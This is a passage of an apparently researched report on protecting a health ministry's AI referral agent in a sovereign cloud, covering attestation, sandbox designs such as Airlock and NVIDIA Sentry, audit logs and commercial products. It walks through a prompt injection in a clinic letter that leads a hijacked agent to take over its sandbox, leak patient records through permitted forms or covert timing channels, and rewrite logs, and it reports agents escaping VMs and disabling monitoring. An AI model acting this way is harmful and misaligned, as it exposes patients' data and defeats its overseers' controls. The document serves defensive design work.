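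The signatures are the most sensitive part of attestation, because anyone who could sign as the chip maker could produce a valid report for an unprotected machine, and the ministry's key server would send that machine the key to the patient files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list stolen signing keys, malicious changes at a supplier and advances against the underlying cryptography among the risks that a customer can't remove. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that the post-quantum standards of the American agency NIST are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat. They didn't say whether attestation is affected.

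In *Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty*, a talk at the IETF's July meeting, Sardar (2026) called European sovereignty "broken" because customers have to trust chip makers outside Europe. He also warned that an attacker can relay a connection to anywhere in the world. This matters for rules on data location because an ordinary attestation report identifies a genuine processor and its software, but not the country the processor is in. A ministry that needs patient files to stay in the country still has to inspect the data centre, or rely on someone who does.

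Techzine's *Europe's sovereign cloud has a blind spot* makes the stronger claim that RISAA, an American surveillance law, obliges Intel and AMD to give intelligence agencies access through a management component in their processors. The article is an opinion piece, and the legal point is far from settled. RISAA widened the range of companies that must assist the agencies, but it isn't obvious that it covers a manufacturer that no longer has access to a chip it has sold. However, a secret order to a chip maker would be hard for an outsider to detect, and no European auditor can rule one out by reading a contract.

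ANSSI's position, which does not depend on this dispute, is that confidential computing isn't sufficient on its own to secure a whole system or to meet section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, the part of the French qualification that deals with foreign law. It says customers should adopt the technology only when the expected benefit exceeds the development cost, and should include the remaining risks in their threat model. An American-owned provider could therefore not obtain the qualification merely by offering confidential VMs, even if it could use them as evidence that it is technically unable to read its customers' data.

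There are few alternatives to the American chips. Arm, a British company, has its own design for confidential VMs, called CCA. Forough and colleagues say that it has been used for agents mostly in research prototypes, and it doesn't by itself protect data on a separate GPU. A ministry running a large model on it would probably still need a confidential GPU from NVIDIA.

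## Do the controls survive if the agent takes over its sandbox?

A confidential VM protects the referral agent from the cloud operator, but it doesn't isolate the agent from the software that checks it. Suppose the hidden sentence in the clinic's letter leads the agent to run a program that exploits a kernel bug and takes over the sandbox. Whether the ministry's rules still apply then depends on where the enforcement point runs. A control fails if the agent takes over a process, kernel or machine that they share.

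Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) report in *Airlock* that agents have escaped containers and virtual machines, and that later audits found some had disabled monitoring or tampered with logs. The group, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, therefore assumes that the agent already controls the operating system it runs on.

### Five places for the enforcement point

| Where the control runs | Example | What the agent must take over to disable it | Protected from the cloud operator? |
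|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's own program | Rules in the prompt or the agent's code | Its own program | No |
| Beside the agent on the same host | OpenShell in its usual form, Tracekit Box | The host | No |
| In the agent's confidential VM | OpenShell moved whole into one confidential VM | That VM's kernel | Yes |
| In a separate confidential VM | Airlock | The other VM, through a narrow link | Yes |
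| On a separate processor | NVIDIA Sentry | The software on that processor | Depends on who administers it |

Rules are easiest to add in the harness, the program that runs the agent's loop, because it already handles every tool call. But NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* calls the harness a poor place for a security guarantee, because developers build it to be modified and it can't protect itself against modification. Safety rules in the harness also contain assumptions about how the model behaves, which go out of date as models improve. A separate checking tool can't guarantee security either if the agent has to call it, since the agent can skip the call.

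*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that runs each job in a Firecracker virtual machine with no network card. Commands from the host, outgoing connections, passwords and changed files all pass through a program on the same host, which sends each request to a separate signing program that makes the decision and signs a record of it. An agent that takes over its VM's kernel still has no network device, and would have to break out onto the host to reach the checking program and the signing key. Ghosh assumes that the host and its administrator can be trusted, and the first version omits Firecracker's jailer, an extra layer of confinement around the program that runs the VM.

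For the ministry, trusting the host means trusting the cloud operator. Putting the agent and the supervisor in one confidential VM avoids this, but they then share a kernel, so an agent that takes over the kernel could also take over the supervisor. Omega's design separates them by privilege level inside the VM, but its prototype does not include that separation.

### Airlock's two confidential VMs

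Airlock runs the agent and the supervisor in separate confidential VMs. It builds on Arm's CCA and adapts OpenShell by moving OpenShell's gateway and supervisor into the second VM, called the Airlock VM. Only the small OpenShell component that starts the agent and forwards its requests stays in the agent's VM.

Before the referral agent starts, trusted firmware on the processor links the two VMs through a region of memory that the host can't read. The firmware also bars the agent's VM from sharing memory with anything else. Nobody can change this arrangement while the VMs run, and the attestation report covers it, so the ministry can verify the link before it sends any credentials. An administrator then gives the gateway the credentials for the task and lists of permitted network destinations and file paths.

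The agent's VM has two connections, one for network traffic and one for files, and the Airlock VM serves both. The agent's root directory is a folder on the Airlock VM. When the agent tries to reach the booking system, the supervisor checks the destination and the type of request, opens the connection through its own network card and replaces the agent's placeholder with the real password.

If the agent controls its VM's kernel, it can forge any request, but the supervisor treats each one as untrusted and applies the same checks. The agent can't open a connection to the Airlock VM either, because the supervisor only makes connections to the agent's side and accepts none from it. If the agent found some unknown route to the internet, the booking system would still refuse it because it lacks the credentials. However, the missing credentials would not stop it from leaking a patient's file it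 had already read.

Some rules do weaken after a takeover. File rules can differ by user, so system processes may be allowed to read more than the agent. The user ID on each file request comes from the agent's kernel, and a hijacked kernel could presumably send a system process's ID instead. The ministry should therefore assume that a captured agent has the file permissions of every user in its VM, and keep files for other tasks out of that VM.

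Credentials can also leak from the service that receives them. If the booking system repeated the password in an error message, the agent would receive it in the reply. Abdollahi and colleagues recommend key-bound tokens for this reason.

### What the separation costs

Abdollahi and colleagues compared Airlock with OpenShell running entirely inside one confidential VM. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol carried out 12 tasks six times in each set-up.

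| Measure | One confidential VM | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task, start to finish | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |
| Local system time per task | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Time per task with the audit log on | Not applicable | 95.0 s | +4% over Airlock without the log |
| Socket throughput | 100% | 30–49% | −51% to −70% |

The 33% became 7% because the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the model. The 7% is rather uncertain, since the agent took a different number of steps each time. Airlock was 4% faster on tasks that mostly used the disk, apparently because the agent happened to need fewer steps. Local time per step, which rose by 28%, is a steadier measure. The group did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

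The drop in throughput matters little for a referral, because even the slowest transfer ran at 4.1 gigabits per second, fast enough to move a one-megabyte patient file in about two milliseconds. Messages of 64 bytes arrived 12% sooner than in the single VM. Programs that save many small changes and wait for each to reach the disk slow down more, with a delay 2.5 times as long, so a ministry shouldn't put a busy database inside the agent's VM.

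All of these measurements come from a small Radxa development board running software that imitated Arm's confidential computing features, because no processor with those features was on sale when the group wrote. The group used a separate emulator to check that the functions worked. The group expects lower overhead on real chips, where the hardware should be able to deliver signals from network cards and disks without going through the host. The comparison also leaves out the overhead of confidential computing itself, since both set-ups used it.

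Airlock's security is argued from its design, and the evaluation did not include attacks on the prototype. A ministry can't buy Airlock today. The group names NVIDIA's Vera and Microsoft's Cobalt as processors it could run on. A version for Intel or AMD would need changes from those companies, and AMD's design is harder to adapt than Intel's.

### Logs that outlast a takeover

If an agent escapes, the ministry will need the log to find out what it did, but an agent that can reach the log can change it. A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which every entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing one entry breaks the match with all the later ones. But an attacker with full access to the log can alter an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that checks an agent's requests on a different machine, detects such a rewrite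 only if the operator has stored the latest fingerprint somewhere the attacker can't change.

An intact log can also be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in an agent's records. A hash chain over the harness's own log exposed none of them, because the log was not altered after the harness wrote it. Comparing it with a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which stores fingerprints of agent logs on a blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal.

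A log can only be complete for channels that the agent can't avoid, so the supervisor's position is useful for auditing as well as blocking. Airlock runs a service in the supervisor's VM that records the policies in force, the decision on each file request, each connection the agent opens and each connection that leaves the machine. The service groups the records, chains them and sends them every two seconds to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. When the agent is idle, it still sends an entry every ten seconds, so an auditor can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

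Each new encrypted web connection waits until the ledger has confirmed its record, which added an average of 259 milliseconds per connection and about 3.8 seconds per task. File accesses, unencrypted web requests and name lookups don't wait, so an attacker who also captured the Airlock VM could hide the last few seconds of them. The attacker could not hide any new encrypted connection made before the capture. Entries from after the capture could not be trusted.

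Each ledger entry copies as much of the records as fits, so an American company would hold file names and network destinations from the ministry's agent. The file names could identify patients if files are named after them. New encrypted connections also wait for the ledger, so a foreign order cutting the ministry off from it would presumably stop the agent from opening any. For a sovereign cloud, the ministry would need an append-only ledger in its own country, run by somebody other than the agent's administrators, such as its audit office.

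The ministry must also be able to delete medical data from the log without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* computes the fingerprints over digests and decisions instead of the stored contents. After the retention period, the system erases the encrypted contents and records the erasure in the chain. An auditor can still verify that each decision took place, but nobody can recover the patient's details.

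Airlock records destinations and file names but not the text the agent sends, so a leak through the referral form would appear in the log as an ordinary connection to the booking system.

### NVIDIA Sentry: a separate processor

Sentry moves the control off the agent's processor and onto NVIDIA's BlueField-4, a data processing unit (DPU). A DPU is a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. In NVIDIA's reference design, the agent runs on the server's main processor under OpenShell, and the card sits on the server's only path to the model. According to NVIDIA (2026), Sentry remains trustworthy even when the rest of the server isn't, because the agent can't reach the card to alter or disable it.

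Sentry includes a proxy. When the referral agent sends the patient's file to the model, the proxy decrypts the request, checks it against Open Policy Agent rules and forwards it if the rules allow. NVIDIA says AI models can also classify the traffic, before or after the proxy forwards it, to detect an agent drifting from its task. In its general advice on agent security, NVIDIA says such risk scores should only reduce an agent's access. That is a good rule for the ministry, because an attacker who fooled the classifier would gain nothing beyond the agent's normal rights.

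Another part reads the server's memory from outside. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026), a deployment guide for the older BlueField-3 card, says this inspection reports every new process, connections that give an outsider a command line on the machine, and fingerprints of the running programs and their libraries. Sentry can combine these reports with information from the proxy and refuse the agent access to the model if an unapproved program is running. However, if the hijacked agent wrote its attack in Python, the fingerprints would probably look normal, because a script is only text that the approved Python program reads.

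Sentry can also quarantine an agent. NVIDIA says this takes milliseconds, which is fast enough to stop an agent from going through many files but may be too slow to protect the first one. A 6,000-character patient record crosses a one-gigabit connection in about 0.05 milliseconds. Only a check that holds the request until it is approved can prevent that loss, so the ministry should put its important rules in the proxy and use quarantine to limit further damage. Cutting off only the agent's access to the model would not be enough either, since a script the agent has already started can run without it.

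### Vendor claims and outside evidence

Nearly all public information about Sentry's performance comes from NVIDIA. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) cites the company for both the millisecond figure and the claim that Sentry lets a server run up to 20% more agents, presumably because the card takes over security work from the main processor. After the September launch, HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* noted that there were few details about what the containment involved.

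Biometric Update's account of NVIDIA's GitHub attack test mentions only OpenShell's checks, so it provides no evidence about Sentry. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* leaves open whether Sentry can reliably detect and prevent all unwanted behaviour, and says much will depend on how well operators configure it. No independent test of Sentry appears to have been published by early December 2026.

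Hardwareluxx also points out that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that monitors them. A ministry that bought the complete design would depend on NVIDIA for both. According to HotHardware, Sentry worked only on NVIDIA's own servers at launch. OpenShell runs on ordinary processors, so a ministry can adopt it without Sentry.

Sentry is also hard to combine with the previous defence against the operator. Its memory inspection would probably fail on a confidential VM, which blocks all reading from outside. The proxy would still work, but it decrypts the patient's file on the card, where a cloud operator who administers the card could presumably read it. To prevent this, the ministry would have to administer the card itself, or verify by attestation that the card runs only software the ministry has approved.

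Abdollahi and colleagues suggest combining the two designs but have not built this. A card like BlueField would take over the Airlock VM's work, and an emerging industry standard would secure the card's link to the agent's confidential VM. The design would have to tie the card's policy to that particular VM and leave no way to bypass it.

### What a captured agent can still do

Neither design stops an agent from misusing a service it is allowed to use, and Abdollahi and colleagues exclude this from their guarantees. The captured agent can still put the patient's record into the referral form's free-text box. The supervisor in the Airlock VM receives a permitted request to the booking system and adds the password. Sentry's proxy can inspect the text if the traffic passes through it, but a classifier would have to distinguish a leak from medical details that belong in a referral to a cardiologist.

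Information-flow labels such as those in FIDES can block a transfer like this one, and Abdollahi and colleagues call them complementary to Airlock. But if the software that tracks the labels runs in the agent's VM, an agent that takes over the VM can relabel the record as harmless. Replacing the free-text box with a few fixed choices would still work after the takeover, as long as the booking system or the supervisor enforces the format.

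A covert channel sends information through something that nobody intended as a connection. Airlock removes the obvious ones between the agent and the host by cutting off shared memory. But the agent's VM still contacts the host when it reads the settings of its virtual devices, and a captured agent could encode data in the values or the timing of these accesses. This matters if the attacker works for the cloud operator, because an administrator could plant the instruction in the clinic's letter, wait for the agent to read the patient's file, and record the pattern on the host. Such a channel is probably slow, but a diagnosis is only a few characters long. Sentry's proxy would not detect it, because nothing crosses the network.

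An attacker who only wants to stop the referrals has an easier job. The host decides when each VM gets processor time, so the operator can freeze the agent at any time. Controls that block the agent when something fails add further ways to stop it. Tracekit Box shuts down the agent's VM if it can't write a required record. With Sentry, a letter that made the agent behave suspiciously could get it quarantined, and a few hundred such letters might keep the service offline for a morning. The ministry therefore needs a way to make bookings by hand.

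Finally, the supervisor is itself software that has to process whatever a hostile agent sends it. Ghosh fed large amounts of malformed data to the parts of Tracekit Box that read such input, including the code for network addresses and file changes. The tests produced nine findings, which are now fixed. Airlock's file server alone is about 2,200 lines of new code, and behind it is a complete Linux kernel. If a flaw let the agent into the Airlock VM, the agent would gain both the credentials and the policy, and only the log entries already in the outside ledger would remain reliable.

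The damage from such a flaw depends on how many agents share the supervisor. Airlock gives each agent's VM a separate Airlock VM, so an attacker who broke into an Airlock VM would get the credentials for only one agent. Sentry's card serves a whole server, which could mean hundreds of agents in a large cloud. The ministry can reduce the damage further by starting a new pair of VMs for each referral and giving the pair only tokens that expire when the referral is done.

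## Where do deployed systems fall short of their designs?

Omega and Airlock are research prototypes, so a ministry that wants its referral agent running this winter has to choose among commercial products. Microsoft Sovereign Cloud is a family of services, some of which run on Microsoft's machines and some on the customer's. AWS's AgentCore is a managed service for running agents. IBM Sovereign Core is software that customers install and operate inside a boundary they define. Agent Launchpad, from the infrastructure company Spectro Cloud, turns an ordinary server into a platform for agents and is in early preview.

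| Product | What separates one agent's work from another's | Where the model runs | Who holds keys and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Sovereign Cloud | In its local agents, each conversation belongs to one user | On the customer's cluster, or at an outside service | The customer can hold the root key for some services |
| AWS AgentCore | A small virtual machine per session, or a shared machine | With any provider the agent calls | Depends on the type of machine |
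| IBM Sovereign Core | A boundary that several departments or customers can share | Inside the boundary, or with approved outside providers | The customer |
| Agent Launchpad | A small virtual machine per run, or an ordinary container | Wherever the policy permits | Software outside the agent's virtual machine |

Wherever a cell offers two options for isolation or model location, the customer chooses, and the second is usually the weaker.

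### Who can log in, and who holds the keys

Microsoft told the French Senate in 2025 that it could not rule out American access to French data. Its October 2026 announcements partly address that problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*, describes Data Guardian, a tool with which a European partner will oversee Microsoft engineers' remote logins to customers' production systems in the EU and EFTA countries. A second tool, Production Touch Ledger, keeps records of this access that nobody can change without detection.

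These tools should make it harder for an engineer to log in unnoticed under a foreign order. But according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Expands Sovereign Cloud Capabilities, Adds EU Data Oversight* (2026), Data Guardian covers only "qualifying" access to "in-scope" systems. Frontier Research's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026), from a little-known publisher, adds that Microsoft is introducing both tools in phases. The ministry should ask which of its systems are in scope, and whether the partner can refuse a login or only watch it. Microsoft can also change a service by updating its software, probably without an engineer logging in to the ministry's systems.

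Customers can now keep the root key, which protects their other encryption keys, in hardware that they or a trusted third party operate. *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026) reports that this option is generally available, although Frontier Research notes that it works only with supported services. Holding the root key this way protects stored patient files, but the agent still needs the readable text in memory. PCtipp's *Microsoft erweitert sein Angebot für digitale Souveränität* lists confidential VMs as generally available on Azure Local, which runs Microsoft's cloud in a customer's own data centre. Microsoft is also introducing attestation before it releases data or keys. The ministry could combine customer-held keys, confidential VMs and attestation, but it would have to check that the attestation covers the agent as well as the machine.

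IBM leaves more of the operation to the customer, who runs the control plane (the software that configures and manages everything else) and keeps the keys, credentials, logs and audit evidence inside its own boundary. IBM is also an American company, so a foreign order could presumably stop its updates and support. But if the ministry runs the software itself and gives IBM no login, the order wouldn't give IBM a way to read patient files.

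### What separates one session from the next

AgentCore creates a separate small virtual machine for each user session. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, the service destroys the machine and clears its memory when the session ends. This is close to what careful operators do, which is to use a fresh sandbox for each task, and the ministry wouldn't have to build it.

The boundary depends on a session ID, which AWS lets the customer's application supply. If a programmer at the ministry used the clinic's name as the ID, two doctors at that clinic could end up in the same session, and the second doctor's agent might be able to read files the first had left, even though the virtual machine was working as designed. A session can also last up to eight hours, so an application that opened one session per doctor each morning would keep a whole day's patient data together. The ministry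 should generate a new random ID for each referral and close the session when the booking is done.

AgentCore has also offered a second type of machine, called Instances, since about August 2026. AWS lets several agents share one of these machines and its files if the application gives them the same session number. The intended use is for specialised agents to work together on one directory of code, tests and documents (InfoQ, 2026). At the ministry, this would let an agent that reads letters from outside clinics leave a file for an agent with wider permissions. Instances run in the customer's own account, and AWS warns that their security and encryption differ from those of the small virtual machines, so a security review of one type doesn't cover the other.

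Spectro Cloud's design follows the recommendations in NVIDIA's OpenShell more closely. Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* describes a small virtual machine for each run, with the supervisor, the decision service and the real credentials outside it. But customers can choose ordinary containers for agents they consider low-risk, and someone who thinks of the referral agent as a booking tool could put it in that category. Spectro Cloud also lists separation between tenants and their networks as something its larger platform adds, so a ministry that starts with the small appliance should check what would keep it apart from another department before sharing the appliance.

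The software that runs Microsoft's local agents restricts each conversation to a single user, but user sign-in is optional in the built-in chat window, according to Microsoft's *What is Agentic Retrieval in Agents and Tools with Foundry Local?* If the ministry left sign-in off, the software would have little basis for telling doctors apart. IBM's product also has to separate departments, since Fierce Network's *IBM drills down to the core of the sovereign AI problem* reports that several departments or customers can share one boundary. A buyer should ask IBM whether each agent session gets its own virtual machine or only its own account.

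### Where the patient's file goes

According to Microsoft, its local agents can keep documents, conversations and agent settings on the customer's premises, with a model on the same cluster answering requests. But the customer can instead connect the agents to an outside model, including one in Microsoft's cloud, and a patient's file would then leave the premises with the model calls. The agents can also connect to outside tool servers, which creates a second route for data to leave.

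IBM's descriptions contain a similar exception. The company says that models and agents run locally "without exporting data or telemetry to external providers", but its product page offers users access to "curated external models". Both can be true because the customer decides whether to allow outside models. The ministry has to decide this for each agent, since a model suitable for drafting press releases may be hosted in the wrong country to process patient files.

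AWS advertises that AgentCore agents can use models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and the last two would normally run outside Amazon's cloud. Running AgentCore in a European region therefore does not by itself keep the model call in Europe. Microsoft's local agents run on Kubernetes, which has permissive network defaults. With either product, the ministry should assume that outbound traffic is open until a test connection from inside the sandbox fails.

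Some information leaves the customer's premises even when the model runs locally. Microsoft receives system metadata from its local agents, and identifiers such as the customer's subscription number and the names of its clusters. These are much less sensitive than a patient's file, but a name like "oncology-referrals" can reveal what a cluster is used for. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would count metadata as customer data, so the ministry would need to know which country receives it. Agent Launchpad keeps its audit record on the customer's premises but can also export it to monitoring products such as Microsoft Sentinel and Splunk. An administrator who turned on the export could send records of the agent's tool calls abroad without changing the agent.

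### Permissions that cover too much

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in its guidance on agents, warns that they can have broad access to systems, data and tools, and that their rapid activity can make unexpected behaviour harder to detect. The people who configure an agent can also have broad access. Microsoft's documentation describes separate roles for developers, who write an agent's instructions, and administrators, who connect agents to tool servers, but both need the same permission, EdgeRAGDeveloper. Anyone the ministry allows to edit a prompt can therefore probably also connect the referral agent to a new server on the internet. A rule on the ministry's own firewall would limit the damage, provided the developers can't edit it.

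The connection between agent and model has a similar weakness. Microsoft's *What is Foundry Local on Azure Local?* describes two ways to protect the model service, a secret API key or a token from Microsoft's identity system. If the token method is switched off on the model service, the agent's requests fail. Microsoft's troubleshooting guide gives the administrator the choice of enabling the token method or clearing one setting so that the agents use the API key. Both fixes restore the service, but the second removes the identity from every model call. An administrator with doctors waiting may well choose the second because it is quicker. Even when the token is used, it identifies the agent platform but apparently not the doctor who made the request.

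### Patches that arrive late

In spring 2026 a flaw in Azure Local could delete customers' virtual machines. The storage company DataON (2026) warned that the flaw affected versions released from January to April. Microsoft stopped offering updates for a time and resumed on 28 May. DataON advised customers to run Microsoft's repair tool immediately rather than wait for the automatic fix. No attacker was involved, but for the ministry the deletion could have been as bad as an attack, since the deleted machine might have contained the supervisor or the only copy of a log.

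A managed service reduces this work but does not eliminate it. AWS explains that a restarted session on AgentCore's Instances may run on a newer machine image with the latest patches, so a session that nobody restarts may continue on the old software. An organisation that uses Instances for long projects has to schedule restarts, whereas the ministry's short referrals would routinely pick up new images if each one started a new session.

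Customers who run the software themselves also depend on how quickly the vendor adapts a fix for their version. Microsoft's *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local* lists compatible versions. The August 2025 release for disconnected sites was matched with a June build of Azure Local, and the September release with an August build. The dates have matched since November 2025, so this particular delay seems to have ended.

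### Running without a connection

Cutting the connection to a foreign supplier is the most thorough protection against it. A model on the ministry's own disconnected servers would keep working through an order like the one in June 2026. It would also send no telemetry abroad, and foreign engineers could not log in.

Owning the servers does not by itself make a cloud independent of its vendor. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm that advises Microsoft's customers, noted that Azure Local normally has to connect to Microsoft at least once every 30 days. Disconnected operation is a separate product that moves the control plane into the customer's building. For the preview version, Microsoft required at least three machines, each with 24 processor cores and 96 GB of memory, before any agents were installed.

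The product also leaves some control with Microsoft. Customers need Microsoft's approval to obtain it, pay under an annual term, and activate the software with a file from Microsoft. The ministry should find out what happens at the end of the term if an American order prevents renewal. Computer Weekly's *Azure Local Disconnected looks the part for sovereignty. It isn't*, an opinion piece from March 2026, questions whether a product that requires its maker's permission should count as sovereign. That is a fair question about buying the product, but a supplier who can refuse a sale has less power than one who can switch off a running service.

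Computer Weekly also found serious technical limits described in Microsoft's documentation for the February release. Kubernetes failed completely at sites with no connection, which mattered for agents because Microsoft's local models and agents both run on it. The disconnected version was limited to about one rack of servers, and the larger version needed a permanent link to Microsoft. By June Microsoft was offering its local agents in a preview for disconnected sites, so it had presumably fixed at least part of the Kubernetes problem. Gaynor (2026), in *Disconnected Operations for Azure Local*, still recommended the product only to organisations that had already invested in Azure Local and its management tools.

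Patching a fully isolated site depends on the customer, whose staff have to carry updates in and logs out. The initial download alone exceeds 250 GB. Microsoft supplies updates as a monthly package, so a fix that just misses one package could wait a month for the next, and the ministry would still have to test and install it. Isolation makes an outside attack less likely in the meantime, but a hostile instruction could still reach the agent in a patient's letter. Staff also need to check the logs for patient data before sending them to Microsoft's support staff.

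A disconnected site also relies on outdated lists of revoked certificates. The chip maker can revoke the certificates behind its attestation reports if somebody steals a signing key. But if the ministry's list is three weeks old, its key server may accept a report signed with a key stolen two weeks ago. These lists are small compared with a software update, so the ministry could import them daily and keep large packages on a monthly schedule.

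Models also go out of date. For its local agents, Microsoft recommends gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Lee and colleagues did not test it, but there is little reason to expect it to protect patient identifiers better than the larger GPT-OSS-120b. The ministry can use other models, since Microsoft lets customers add their own, and Microsoft (2026) announced support for much larger ones on current NVIDIA chips. Someone would still have to import each new model and repeat the security tests before doctors used it.

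Complete isolation doesn't suit the referral agent, which has to send bookings to a cardiologist's clinic. The ministry needs a network that reaches the country's hospitals and clinics but not the supplier. Microsoft offers a limited-connectivity option that links only the control plane to its cloud and keeps other traffic local, but this still gives Microsoft a connection. PCtipp reports that another option, in public preview, moves workloads from connected to disconnected operation. The ministry could then receive patches normally and cut the link in a crisis, but it should rehearse the change first, since an agent may depend on an outside service that nobody has listed.

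### AgentKernel and its rivals

Organisations that don't buy a finished product often assemble one from open-source parts. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, compare six such systems with their own design, a security layer that checks an agent's identity, inputs, memory and actions. Like NVIDIA, they object to putting the checks in the same program as the agent. They read the public documentation and source code as of May 2026, with these results for the four systems they class as agent runtimes:

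| System | How it runs | Weakness that Zou and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| AIOS | A web service with agents in the same process | No login check on its interface |
| OpenFang | One program that contains its own agents | Checks don't cover the internal actions of agents outside it |
| SmythOS | A library inside the customer's program | Code in that program can bypass the access rules |
| Letta | A separate server that manages agents' memory | Tools run without isolation by default |

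The fifth system, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, also runs in the same process as the agents it governs, and Microsoft documents it as application-level governance. The sixth, nono, confines programs with Landlock and a similar feature on Apple computers, but does not track where an agent's information came from.

These findings are useful because anyone can check them in the code. A ministry evaluating Letta, for example, could quickly see whether its tools run in a sandbox. The overall ranking deserves much less weight because Zou and colleagues took every compared feature from the AgentKernel design and assigned the ratings themselves. They describe those ratings as qualitative and unaudited. They gave no rival credit for linking high-level permissions to the kernel's system calls, a central feature of AgentKernel. A comparison based on start-up time or years in production would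 probably have favoured a different system.

The paper's stated contributions are a diagnosis, an architecture, a security analysis and the comparison, none of which is an attack on a working system. AgentKernel's guarantee also assumes that agents can reach models, tools and storage only through its three adapters, and Zou and colleagues leave it to whoever deploys the system to enforce this. If a programmer left a database password in the agent's environment, the agent could bypass AgentKernel too.

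### Who has tested any of this

Most public evidence about the four commercial products comes from their vendors. AWS states in its security guide that agent code "cannot access other customers' workloads or escape the VM boundary". That describes the intended design, but agents have escaped virtual machines elsewhere. A public test by outsiders paid to break out would be better evidence, but there seems to be none for these products.

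Microsoft has measured the virtual machine that manages disconnected sites against a security benchmark from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit organisation. New default settings raised the share of the benchmark's rules that the machine met from 76% to 88%. Microsoft says the remaining gaps are deliberate and that some are necessary for Azure Local to work. The comparison covers the operating system's configuration, so it can't show whether a hijacked agent could escape its sandbox.

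Frontier Research reports that AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, physically and logically separate from its other regions. It also reports that AWS planned a more direct test of independence, an exercise on 24 October to isolate its network backbone. The exercise would test whether the service can continue when the link to the rest of Amazon fails, which a contract cannot demonstrate. AWS would be testing its own service, so the ministry would have to run its own agent during a similar exercise to learn whether referrals continue.

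Surveys provide some of the information missing from vendors' marketing. PCtipp cites one by Bitkom, the German digital industry association, in which 73% of companies worried about their dependence on American technology, up from 38% in 2024. Some of Bitkom's members sell alternatives and would gain from that worry, though the rise is large enough that it probably reflects a real change. A Cloud Security Alliance survey found little confidence in current identity systems for agents, but many of the Alliance's members are security vendors. Neither survey measured how often agents escaped their sandboxes or sent data to the wrong country.
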